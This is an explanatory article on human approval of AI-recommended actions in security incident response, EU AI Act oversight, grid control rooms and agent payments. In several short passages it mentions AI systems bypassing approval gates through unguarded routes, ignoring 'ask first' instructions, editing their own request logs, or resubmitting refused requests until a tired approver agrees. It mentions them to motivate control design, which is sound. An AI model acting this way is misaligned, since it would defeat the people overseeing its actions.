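# Human Approval of AI-Recommended Actions: Authority, Information and Decision Deadlines

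## Recommendations, approvals and incident response: the basic terms

Human approval of AI-recommended actions means that an AI system proposes an action and a person must agree before it happens. Organisations use it where an AI system can work out the next step faster than their staff can, but a wrong step would cost money, interrupt a service or harm someone. Typical actions are isolating a computer, paying an invoice and changing a production system (the live system that customers depend on).

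Suppose a company runs its own mail server. At 3 a.m. the monitoring software records the server sending several gigabytes to an address it has never contacted. An AI system reads the alert, compares it with the past week's logs and proposes disconnecting the server from the network. This is a *recommendation*, an action that an AI system proposes and that takes effect only if someone or something with authority adopts it. At night the company leaves decisions about the mail server to the on-call engineer, so she is the *approver*, the person entitled to approve, reject or change a recommendation. Her phone shows an *approval request*, a message containing the recommendation and any supporting information, which here might include the destination address, the volume of data and a warning that 400 employees will have no mail until someone reconnects the server.

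If she approves, the recommendation becomes an *authorised instruction*, a command from a person or rule with the authority to give it to carry out a stated action. The network software will not cut the connection until she approves, because the company has built in an *approval gate*, a technical block that prevents an action from running until a valid approval exists. The *scope* of her approval is the exact actions, targets and period it covers. She has agreed only to disconnect one server until 9 a.m., so her approval does not cover disconnecting the backup server or wiping a disk, even if either seems sensible at the time.

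She may also be asleep. The request therefore has a *decision deadline*, the time by which she must answer before it expires or passes to someone else. This might be ten minutes, but the right figure depends on how fast the damage grows and how fast people answer. The company also has to choose a *default on expiry*, which is whether the system holds, acts or passes the request on if the deadline passes without an answer. *Escalation* means passing a decision to someone with more authority, knowledge or availability. If this is her fortieth request of the week and the other thirty-nine were harmless, she may well read it less carefully than the first. *Approval fatigue* is this decline in attention from answering many approval requests, most of them harmless.

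### Ability, permission and responsibility

The AI system is able to disconnect the mail server if it can reach the network controls and has an account with sufficient rights. It has permission if the company, through a policy or a person with authority, has agreed that it may. Responsibility lies with whoever has to explain the outage and put it right afterwards. People easily take one of these three as proof of another, for example by assuming that the system must have been allowed to act because it had access.

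When an AI system can take an action it does not have permission to take, the reason is usually ordinary. Access rights on network equipment can be coarse, so an account that lets the system read the state of a connection also lets it close one. Someone may have granted extra rights for a migration and forgotten to remove them. Often the system needs the ability in advance because it will carry out the action itself seconds after the engineer agrees.

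A company can require approval by writing "ask first" into the AI system's instructions, but the system can still act without approval if it doesn't follow them. An approval gate in the network software blocks the command unless there is a valid approval, even if the AI system ignores its instructions. The gate only covers commands that pass through it. If the AI system can also log in to the mail server and shut it down from inside, a gate on the network connection won't prevent the shutdown.

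Some people also have permission to take an action but lack the ability. The head of IT, for example, may have the authority to order the disconnection but not know how to perform it.

Responsibility stays with people and organisations, since nobody can fine or dismiss an AI system. It might fall on the engineer who approved the action, on the manager who made her the approver, or on whoever configured the alerts. Problems arise when someone is responsible but has no real power to decide. An engineer who sees one line of text with a yes and a no button, and who cannot reach anyone to ask, does little more than add her name to a log. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations give everyone with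 incident duties the authority those duties need, and that they write the roles into policy. Such a policy typically states which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. The guidance notes that leadership may hold the decision on shutting down or rebuilding a critical service. The owner of the mail service may know best how an outage would affect the organisation but have no authority to order one.

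### The life of an approval request

A request can pass through eight states, though no single request passes through all of them.

| State | What has happened | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The AI system has put forward an action, and no approver has seen it | Pending |
| Pending | The request has reached an approver and the deadline is running | Approved, rejected, changed or expired |
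| Approved | The approver has agreed to a stated scope | Executed, or no action if the approval runs out first |
| Rejected | The approver has refused | Reviewed |
| Changed | The approver has altered the action, target or period | Approved in the new form, or a fresh proposal |
| Expired | The deadline has passed without an answer | The default on expiry |
| Executed | The system has carried out the action | Reviewed |
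| Reviewed | Someone has compared the result with what the request promised | Changes to rules, deadlines or the AI system |

Most of the difficulty arises between states. A request can sit in a queue between "proposed" and "pending", and if the deadline is counted from the proposal, half the time may have passed before the engineer's phone rings. A similar delay can follow approval. If she agrees at 3.08 and the network software acts at 3.40, a colleague may have found in the meantime that the transfer was a new backup job. An approval therefore needs an end time, and before an action with serious consequences, the gate should also check that the conditions behind the approval still hold.

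The engineer might prefer to block only the suspicious address and leave the rest of the mail running. As approver, she can make that change. But if the AI system changes the action after she has agreed to it, the result is a new recommendation and needs a new approval.

If the default is to hold, the server stays connected whether the request is rejected or expires. A rejection records a judgement, whereas an expiry shows only that nobody answered, perhaps because nobody saw the message. A system that records both as "not approved" hides a staffing problem, and one that resubmits the same request after every refusal will eventually reach someone tired enough to approve it. Review should cover refusals and expiries as well as the actions that ran, and it depends on good records. Nelson and colleagues recommend protecting the integrity and confidentiality of incident records and limiting access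 to authorised staff. These protections would fail if an AI system could edit the log of its own requests.

### Standing authorisation and reversibility

A *standing authorisation* is approval in advance for a defined class of actions. It avoids the delay of asking each time when the company already knows it would say yes. The head of IT might sign a rule under which the AI system may disconnect any single office laptop that shows signs of ransomware (software that locks files for extortion), for up to four hours, and no more than five laptops in a night. She has still made the decision, but earlier and without seeing the particular case, so the limits in the rule have to replace the judgement she would have used.

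Security teams had arrangements of this kind long before AI systems proposed actions. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider having their technology perform some containment automatically, such as quarantining malicious software or moving an infected machine to an isolated network. They also suggest considering whether to let an internet provider act automatically against certain attacks on the organisation's behalf. They class both suggestions as "considerations", things an organisation should think about doing. They make it a full recommendation that human incident handlers must be able to choose containment actions themselves, instead of or alongside the automated ones.

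Whether an action suits a standing authorisation depends largely on its reversibility, meaning how completely, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo it. Disconnecting a mail server takes minutes to undo, but wiping its disk may destroy mail that exists nowhere else, along with traces an investigator would need. An action's reversibility can also change with circumstances, since wiping the disk is much less serious if a tested backup from midnight exists.

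A rough calculation shows how this affects who must approve. Let *p* be the probability that the 3 a.m. transfer is a theft, *L* the further loss if it is and the server stays connected, and *C* the cost of a night without mail. Disconnecting costs *C* whether or not the theft is real, while waiting costs *pL* on average. If disconnecting stops the loss, it is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *C/L*. With invented figures of €5,000 for *C* and €100,000 for *L*, that means any probability above 5%, and a company could reasonably let the AI system act at once and tell the engineer afterwards. If the proposal were to wipe the disk, and the lost mail were worth €2 million, *C/L* would be 20, so wiping would cost more than waiting even if the theft were certain.

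The calculation can be unreliable because the estimate of *p* may come from the same AI system that made the recommendation, and at 3 a.m. nobody has checked it. A reversible action limits the damage from a bad estimate, provided somebody is watching and can reverse it. An irreversible action needs a person who can question the estimate, and sometimes a second person or a more senior one.

Waiting can also be risky. Mailboxes could be stolen while the server stays connected, and the company cannot undo that theft, whereas it can reconnect a server in the morning. Defaulting to "hold" when an approval request expires therefore makes sense for wiping the disk but may be the worse choice for disconnecting the server.

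### Incident response, and where approvals fall in it

The night at the mail server is an example of incident response, the organised work of preparing for security incidents, finding them, limiting the damage and returning to normal. Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from US federal law. It is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system, or one that breaks laws or security policies or imminently threatens to. Any login or software update is an "event", and an event with negative consequences is an "adverse event". Not every adverse event is an incident, and confirming that one is often takes further analysis.

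NIST's Special Publication 800-61, Revision 3, its guidance on incident response, became final in April 2025 and replaced a version from 2012. The older version described incident response as a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which fed back into preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams cannot leave the lessons until the end. Revision 3 therefore sorts the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Improvement runs alongside all six. Organisations may use whichever model suits them, and the older terms make it easier to follow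 an incident over a single night.

A company settles most questions of authority before an incident. It writes down who may disconnect what, signs its standing authorisations and agrees with outside providers what they may do without asking. Nelson and colleagues say contracts should specify a provider's authority, including any restriction on operational decisions such as immediately deactivating a service. Preparation also includes exercises. Holding one at 3 a.m. can reveal problems such as an approver's phone silencing notifications at night.

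Detection covers monitoring events and analyzing them to identify suspected incidents. There are usually too many events for people to review, so Nelson and colleagues advise using technical tools to filter them down to a number a person can read. An AI system with permission to read the logs can do this work without an approval for every step, since reading changes nothing. Declaring an incident, by contrast, sets the response plan in motion, so the company should have criteria for it in advance.

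*Containment* is action that stops an incident from spreading, such as disconnecting a system, and the engineer's approval request is for this kind of action. Investigators sometimes want to leave an attacker connected so they can watch. Nelson and colleagues advise talking to the legal department first, because the attacker may use the delay to break into other systems. The approver may know about such a plan when the AI system recommending disconnection has no information about it. If the decision is too large for her to make, she escalates it. (NIST calls bringing in higher management "elevation" and generally uses "escalation" to mean adding resources or time.) Her approval to disconnect the server does not cover eradication, which follows containment and includes deleting malicious software, disabling stolen accounts and closing the hole the attacker used.

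Recovery involves a *resumption decision*, the decision that a stopped system or activity may start again. It requires more evidence than the decision to stop. A suspicion was enough to disconnect the server, but reconnecting it requires some reason to believe that the attacker is gone. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking restored systems for signs of compromise, fixing the root causes before production use, and confirming with the system's owners that the restoration worked. They also recommend telling everyone with recovery duties which authorisations each part of the plan requires. If the network software automatically reconnects the server when the engineer's approval expires at 9 a.m., nobody will have made a resumption decision.

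In the learning stage, the company writes an after-action report and, especially after major incidents, meets to discuss what happened, what people did and how well it worked. For approvals, it would want to know whether the engineer had the facts she needed, how much of her ten minutes remained when she first saw the request, and whether a standing authorisation would have worked better. Some incidents also create a legal duty to notify regulators or the people affected.

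### Human overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this into law, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A tool for disconnecting an office mail server may well fall outside that class.

Article 14 concerns design, so it mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with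 a stop button or something similar.

None of this creates a general duty to obtain approval before each action. On a plain reading, a system could comply by acting at once and letting its overseer reverse the result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

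Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Without this requirement, a provider could build a working stop button and the deployer could assign it to someone who isn't authorised to press it. Deployers must also suspend the system when they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, and must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

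One paragraph of Article 26 allows approval after the fact. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a particular suspect must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. The paragraph exempts the initial identification of a suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence.

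As of October 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report explains in *The EU AI Act* (2026) that entry into force often only begins a transition period in EU law, and that regulators can enforce an obligation from its date of application.

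High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendment also softened the duty in Article 4 of the Act, which already applies and covers AI systems of every risk class. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

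## Electricity control rooms: when advice becomes an order

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match from second to second, and in North America no single company runs the whole grid. An operator in one company's control room often has to tell staff at another company, sometimes by telephone, to change what their equipment is doing. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and enforces mandatory reliability standards, which include a formal rule on when such a call is an order. NERC wrote the rule for conversations between people, but it applies fairly directly to advice from software.

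### NERC's definition of an order

NERC calls an order an "Operating Instruction". Its glossary defines this as a command to change or preserve the state, status, output or input of equipment on the Bulk Electric System, which is roughly the high-voltage network and the larger power stations. The command must come from operating personnel responsible for running that system in real time. Discussing general information, or possible ways to solve a problem on the grid, does not count as a command.

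Suppose an operator calls a power station and asks whether it could drop to 300 megawatts within 15 minutes. The station's staff can discuss this without changing the output. If she says "reduce to 300 megawatts", she has given an order. "Stay at 420 megawatts" is also an order, because the definition covers preserving a state as well as changing one. A recommendation on her screen is not an order, however urgent it looks, because software is not operating personnel. It becomes an authorised instruction only when she issues it as a command.

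NERC took years to settle on this wording. Its older standards used the term "directives", and in October 2009 the ISO/RTO Council, an association of grid operators, asked whether the term covered routine instructions or only those given in actual and anticipated emergencies. The law firm Balch & Bingham describes a 2012 reading that limited the formal repeat-back procedure to declared emergencies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator that approves NERC's standards, wanted a broader duty to obey. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (IRO-001-4) quotes FERC's view that directives should be mandatory "at all times, and not just during emergencies". NERC then replaced "Reliability Directive" with "Operating Instruction" in its operating standards, so staff no longer have to work out whether an emergency exists before they know whether they must obey.

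### Issue, repeat back, confirm

NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002-4) governs how people give and receive these orders. A spoken order between two people follows this procedure.

1. The operator issues the instruction.
2. The receiver repeats it, though not necessarily word for word, or asks the operator to issue it again.
3. The operator confirms that the repetition was correct. If it was wrong, she reissues the instruction and the receiver repeats it again.

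If the receiver doesn't respond or doesn't understand the order, the operator must take "an alternative action". NERC doesn't specify which action, so she might call a different station or switch equipment directly from the control room. She can't treat silence as agreement, or record the order as delivered and move on.

The repetition mainly catches mishearing. If staff at a station running at 420 megawatts hear "reduce by 300" instead of "reduce to 300", they will cut output to 120 megawatts and leave the operator with a larger problem than before. Individual companies add their own checks. SnoPUD's *Communications*, a procedure from a public utility in Washington State, requires both people to identify themselves when they give or take a switching order. It also requires the system operator to speak directly to the employee in charge of the switch, so that nobody relays the order.

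Written orders, and spoken ones sent to many receivers at once, get a lighter check, in which the sender has to verify only that at least one receiver got the message. If a message goes to twelve power stations, one acknowledgement satisfies the standard, even if the other eleven stations did not receive it. A utility that let an AI system draft such messages would lose the step in which each receiver repeats the order back, unless it added that step itself.

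NERC also treats routine operation and emergencies differently. At all times, companies that issue orders must have a written procedure that includes the three steps, train operators before they issue any orders, and assess at least once every twelve months whether staff follow the procedure and whether it works. If a repeat-back is skipped during routine operation, it is up to the company to find and correct the lapse. Skipping it in an emergency directly violates the standard, and NERC rates the violation as severe if it results in instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or cascading failures. Companies can prove compliance with time-stamped voice recordings, which they must normally keep for at least 90 days, or with transcripts and dated logs.

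FERC approved the standard in April 2015. The use of one procedure for routine and emergency communication is deliberate. NERC's *COM-002-4 Rationale and Technical Justification* argues that it makes communication more consistent and reduces confusion in stressful emergencies. People are more likely to repeat an order correctly in an emergency if they do it every day.

### Who may give orders, and who may refuse them

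A company's authority to give orders depends on its role on the grid. A Reliability Coordinator oversees a wide area. Transmission Operators run the high-voltage lines, and Balancing Authorities balance supply and demand within their own areas. Generator Operators run power stations, and Distribution Providers deliver electricity to customers. IRO-001-4 sets out the coordinator's authority, and NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) sets out the rest.

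| Who gives the order | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| Reliability Coordinator | Transmission Operators, Balancing Authorities, Generator Operators, Distribution Providers |
| Transmission Operator | Balancing Authorities, Generator Operators, Distribution Providers |
| Balancing Authority | Transmission Operators, Generator Operators, Distribution Providers |

Transmission Operators and Balancing Authorities can give each other orders, because fixing an overloaded line may upset the balance of supply and demand, and restoring that balance may overload a line. Both must obey the Reliability Coordinator, which can settle a conflict between them.

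The receiver may refuse only if the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. For example, a station can refuse to raise its output if its boiler has failed or if it would have to run a turbine beyond its rated limits. Receivers who can't comply must tell whoever gave the order. If they relied on a safety rule or legal requirement to refuse, they must also be able to produce a copy of it later.

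Neither disagreement nor cost is an accepted reason to refuse an order. A station manager who thinks the operator has misjudged the situation can say so, but he still has to reduce output. NERC treats every unjustified failure to obey a Reliability Coordinator as a severe violation. This strictness makes sense because station staff can see their own turbines but usually not the flows on lines 200 kilometres away. It also makes the quality of the order depend almost entirely on the person who gives it.

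NERC also requires Transmission Operators and Balancing Authorities to give their control room staff the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring, assessment and control equipment. An operator can therefore refuse to let a technician take down displays she needs during a difficult hour.

### Deadlines set by the network

A power line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags. If it touches a tree or its protective equipment disconnects it, its power shifts at once to other lines, which may then overload too. Voltage and the ability of generators to stay in step with one another also limit how much power the network can carry, and either can fail much faster than a line heats up. Engineers study the network in advance to find how much it can safely carry.

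The most serious of these limits are what NERC calls *interconnection reliability operating limits*, whose violation could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages. Each has a *Tv*, which NERC's glossary defines as the longest a violation can last before the risk to the wider grid becomes greater than acceptable. The glossary caps Tv at 30 minutes, but a limit that protects against a faster kind of failure can have a much shorter one. TOP-001-6 forbids Transmission Operators from staying outside an interconnection reliability operating limit continuously for longer than its Tv.

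The same standard requires an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. The longest permitted Tv is also 30 minutes, so a violation that only the assessment could reveal might in theory reach its time limit before anyone knew of it. Operators must also monitor equipment and power flows between assessments, which should reveal most overloads sooner.

A different deadline applies when a large power station suddenly fails. Under NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*, BAL-002-3, a Balancing Authority that suffers a large enough loss must correct its *area control error*, which measures how far its area's supply is from matching its demand and its agreed exchanges with neighbours. The authority must return this error to zero, or to its earlier value if the area was already short of power. It has 15 minutes from when the station's output begins to fall, as defined in the standard's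 2015 draft. It uses spare generating capacity to do this, and must restore that capacity within a further 90 minutes in case something else fails.

Long delays are dangerous on an electricity network, but the exact limit of 15 minutes is a human choice. People pick a figure that operators can meet and regulators can check. An older rule, which NERC replaced in 1996, allowed ten minutes, according to NERC's *Disturbance Control Performance* (2015). A company setting a deadline for software approvals has to make the same choice, often with less engineering to guide it.

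NERC exempts an authority from the 15-minute deadline during a declared energy emergency, when the authority is already using its spare capacity and has too little left to cover its largest single loss. When FERC approved the previous version of the standard in 2017, it was concerned about how companies might extend the period. According to NERC's petition for the current version, FERC ordered NERC to make them inform the Reliability Coordinator, which is senior to them, and give it a recovery plan with a new target time.

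Some failures leave no time for a telephone call, so grid companies install *remedial action schemes*, equipment that detects conditions engineers have specified in advance and responds automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator. In effect, the company authorises these actions in advance. TOP-001-6 requires Transmission Operators to monitor the status of these schemes, because a plan that relies on automatic action fails if someone has switched the equipment off.

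### A recommendation to reduce a generator's output

The following case uses invented figures. A line has an interconnection reliability operating limit of 1,000 megawatts and a Tv of 30 minutes. At 14:00 the flow rises to 1,060 megawatts. A power station near one end of the line is producing 420 megawatts. For each megawatt that it cuts and another station replaces, the flow on the line falls by half a megawatt. Removing the excess of 60 megawatts therefore requires the station to cut its output by 120 megawatts, to 300. The station can change its output by 10 megawatts a minute, so the cut takes 12 minutes.

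| Time | What happens | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The flow passes the limit and the 30 minutes begin | 0 |
| 14:00–14:02 | Software detects the violation and recommends reducing the station to 300 megawatts | 2 |
| 14:02–14:08 | The operator checks the recommendation, asks the station whether it can comply, and arranges replacement power | 6 |
| 14:08–14:10 | She issues the order, the station repeats it and she confirms | 2 |
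| 14:10–14:11 | Station staff prepare the change | 1 |
| 14:11–14:23 | Output falls to 300 megawatts | 12 |

The station has no duty to reduce its output until the operator gives the order at 14:08, because her earlier question to its staff was only a discussion of options and the software's recommendation was not binding. Since a Balancing Authority must keep total supply steady, it will probably have to order another station to produce 120 megawatts more, and that station must also repeat the order back. The Transmission Operator must also tell the Reliability Coordinator what it did to bring the line back within its limit.

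Everything except the operator's review takes 17 minutes, so she could spend up to 13 minutes on it. She used six, leaving seven to spare. A short conversation with the station before the order can save a great deal of time later. Suppose she had skipped her question to the station, and at 14:10 its staff replied that running below 350 megawatts would break the terms of their environmental permit, which is a valid ground for refusal. She would have 20 minutes left. A similar station elsewhere would need 15 of them for the call, the preparation and the reduction, so she would have five minutes to find that station and check that the new plan is sound.

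If the software produced its recommendation instantly, she would gain only two minutes, because most of the time in this example is spent waiting for the generator to change its output. If the software had predicted the overload at 13:40, she would have gained 20 minutes and could have kept the line within its limit throughout.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

NERC's requirements on giving and obeying orders don't mention AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more general advice to owners and operators of all kinds of critical infrastructure. *Operational technology* means the computers and equipment that monitor and control physical processes, including those in power stations and on the grid. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidance on 3 December with the National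 Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

CISA and its partner agencies accept that AI could make such organisations more efficient and improve their decisions. The risks they name include models of a physical process drifting over time and safety processes being bypassed. They call for clear procedures that keep a person in the loop and for continuous monitoring of the AI's performance.

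Drift could make the recommended cut in the example above too small. The figure of 120 megawatts depends on the estimate that each megawatt cut takes half a megawatt off the line. If a new solar farm or a change in the network lowers that share to 0.4, the same cut removes only 48 megawatts, and the line stays 12 megawatts above its limit. The operator may not find out until 14:23, with seven minutes left. This could happen even if the order was clear and the station repeated it back correctly and complied in full.

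A bypass could be as simple as a connection that lets the AI system change a generator's output without anyone issuing an order. An approval gate would have to cover that route too. NERC defines Operating Instructions as commands from operating personnel, so on a plain reading the term excludes signals that software sends on its own, and the repeat-back rules would not apply to them.

### The operator's own judgement

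NERC's rules make it possible to learn afterwards who gave an order, when, and whether the recipient understood it, but much less about how the operator reached her decision. An operator who spends six minutes testing a recommendation and one who reads it out after six seconds can leave identical voice recordings. Both would also do equally well in the yearly assessment under COM-002-4, which covers how well people follow the communication procedure. Approval fatigue would make the six-second reading more likely.

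The repeat-back can't make up for this, because it only checks that the receiver's words match the operator's. If the recommendation was wrong, the station would still receive it as an order. The station's staff would refuse the order only if it was impossible, dangerous or unlawful, so they would cut output by 120 megawatts even if the grid needed a cut of 150.

Other safeguards include the Reliability Coordinator, who watches the same area, and the operator's regular assessment of the grid, which she can compare with the recommendation. The comparison won't reveal a faulty substation measurement if the AI system and the assessment both use it. TOP-001-6 requires redundant, separately routed data connections within the primary control centre, and a test of them at least every 90 days. This protects against losing the data, but both connections can carry the same faulty measurement.

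To assess operators' judgement, a utility could log when each recommendation appeared, what the operator opened before she called, and how often she changed or rejected the advice. A low rejection rate could mean either good software or inattentive operators. Training simulators offer a better test, because the utility could insert recommendations it knows are wrong, some only slightly, and count how many the operators catch within the time allowed.

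## Agent payments: tying a person's approval to one transaction

Hours may pass between a manager approving a payment and a bank sending it, and most payments have no step where the order is repeated back to the person who gave it, as happens in a control room. Payment companies therefore use cryptography to tie an approval to one amount and one recipient, so that a bank can refuse a payment that no longer matches what the person approved.

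When a manager approves a payment, accounting software often just writes "approved, 10:04" next to her name in a log. This is weak evidence because anyone who can edit the database, including an AI agent with broad access, could have written the entry, and it may not record which bank account the manager saw. Even a genuine entry doesn't stop somebody from changing the payment afterwards. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

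A digital signature is much harder to fake. The manager's phone or security key holds a secret number, the private key, and the bank holds a matching public key. The device calculates the signature from the private key and the exact details of the payment. The bank uses the public key to check the signature against the payment it is about to send. If one digit of the amount differs, the check fails, and nobody can produce a signature for the altered payment without the private key. The signature protects only the details that went into the calculation, so the payment system's designers have to choose them carefully.

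### Dynamic linking in EU payment law

The EU wrote a version of this idea into its payment rules before AI agents were buying anything. For most online payments, a bank or other payment company must use *strong customer authentication*, which checks at least two of three things: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the check to produce an authentication code that the bank accepts only once. For remote payments, the regulation adds *dynamic linking*, which works as follows.

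1. The bank shows the payer the amount and the payee.
2. The payer authenticates, which generates a code specific to that amount and payee.
3. The bank checks that the code matches the amount and payee she originally agreed to.
4. If either has changed, the code is invalid.

The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process. Otherwise, malicious software could show her a €500 payment to a plumber while she authenticated a €5,000 payment to a thief.

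Banks can choose the technology. The European Commission mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as options. The European Banking Authority, which answers questions about the rules, says the payer's device need not calculate the code, so a bank could generate it on its own servers and store it with the payment details. If the payer later disputed the payment, she would have to trust the bank's records to some extent, whereas an outside expert could check a signature from her own device.

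Article 5, which sets out dynamic linking, refers to the payee's identity but doesn't mention an account number. One question to the European Banking Authority assumes that the payee means an IBAN, the international form of an account number. *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, another question to the Authority, asks whether the authentication code could cover only a meaningful part of the payee's identifier. If the account changes, a code that covers the whole IBAN will fail, but one that covers only a supplier's name might still work.

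Batch payments have a similar gap. A company may approve thousands of payments at once, and the code must cover the total amount and the specified payees. On a plain reading of this rule, someone could move €10,000 from one payee in the batch to another without changing the total or the list of payees.

Several exemptions from strong authentication also matter to companies. A bank may skip it for a payee on the payer's list of trusted beneficiaries. The list is a form of standing authorisation, but adding a payee to it requires strong authentication. A bank may also skip strong authentication for companies that use dedicated payment processes, if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure. Large supplier payments may well go through such a process, and exactly what an approval covers then depends on how the company and its bank set it up.

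### A request to the approver's own device

The manager who has to approve an AI agent's recommendation is often away from the computer where the agent works. *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (CIBA) is an open standard for this situation. The application that needs the approval (the "client") sends a request over a direct connection (the "back channel") to an identity server, which contacts the manager on a separate device.

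In 2026 IBM presented a CIBA-based design with Auth0, which makes login and identity software, and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys. IBM's description promotes the three companies' products and reports no test results. The process it describes has five steps.

1. An agent on IBM's watsonx.ai platform analyses data and proposes an action.
2. A policy engine decides whether the action needs a person's authorisation. Routine actions go ahead without one.
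3. For a high-risk action, Auth0's software sends a request to the person authorised to decide. IBM's example is "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X".
4. That person reads the request and approves or rejects it.
5. Where the company wants the strongest proof, approving also means physically tapping a YubiKey, a small device that produces cryptographic evidence that someone was there.

Under CIBA, the identity server sets an expiry time for each request. If the manager approves before then, the server issues an access token, a digital pass that the application can present to another system. If she doesn't answer in time, the server issues no token, so the default is to hold the payment, provided the payment system requires a token.

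The separate device helps because an agent that controls its own computer still can't press a button on the manager's phone. It doesn't stop criminals who target the phone. A Yubico product manager writes in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that attackers intercept phone approvals by deceiving people or by moving a victim's number to a different SIM card. The article recommends hardware keys, which Yubico sells, and says each tap produces a signature tied to one approval request.

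A signature tied to the request may still not cover every detail of the payment. IBM's example includes an amount and a vendor's name but no account number. IBM doesn't explain whether the signature covers the account, or whether the payment system compares the approved details with the transfer it sends. A YubiKey has no screen, so the manager has to trust her phone or computer to display the same details that the key signs.

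### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, mainly for AI agents that shop on someone's behalf. The current version is 0.2, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups are continuing to develop it. Some guides, including one by the payment company Worldline, still use names from version 0.1, such as "Intent Mandate."

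A mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorised. AP2 version 0.2 has two types. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker. Users therefore sign on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and software with fixed rules checks the mandates.

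If the user is present, the merchant first signs a finished checkout. The agent prepares the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate and sends them to the trusted surface, where the user reads and signs them. Each mandate contains a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from its exact contents. The company that holds the user's card details checks the Payment Mandate before it releases a payment credential. The merchant then checks that the hash in the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it created. If anyone has altered the checkout, the two won't match and the merchant must reject the mandate.

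If the user will be absent, she signs "open" mandates in advance, which set limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find. AP2's examples include buying shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. The agent must first repeat back its understanding of her request, and she confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. She can limit the budget and payment methods and, according to Eco's guide to the protocol, the merchants and items.

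The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and presents them alongside the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the user's limits. A merchant who is unsure what the user wanted can require the user to come back and confirm.

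AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows but sets no fixed period. A mandate to buy concert tickets might last an hour, while one to buy shoes when the price drops might need weeks. The longer period gives an attacker or a faulty agent more time to misuse the mandate. Once an agent has used an open mandate, it may not present another until it receives a rejection for the first, a rule meant to stop it from buying tickets from several sellers on one authorisation. Because the rule binds the agent, another company in the chain would have to notice if the agent broke it.

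The specification also lets merchants and payment companies accept mandates signed by an approved agent provider instead of the user. This signature proves that the provider vouched for the user's consent, which is weaker evidence than a signature made with the user's own key.

### Singapore's guidance on AI agents in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists eight companies that helped develop it, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect, so financial institutions do not have to follow it.

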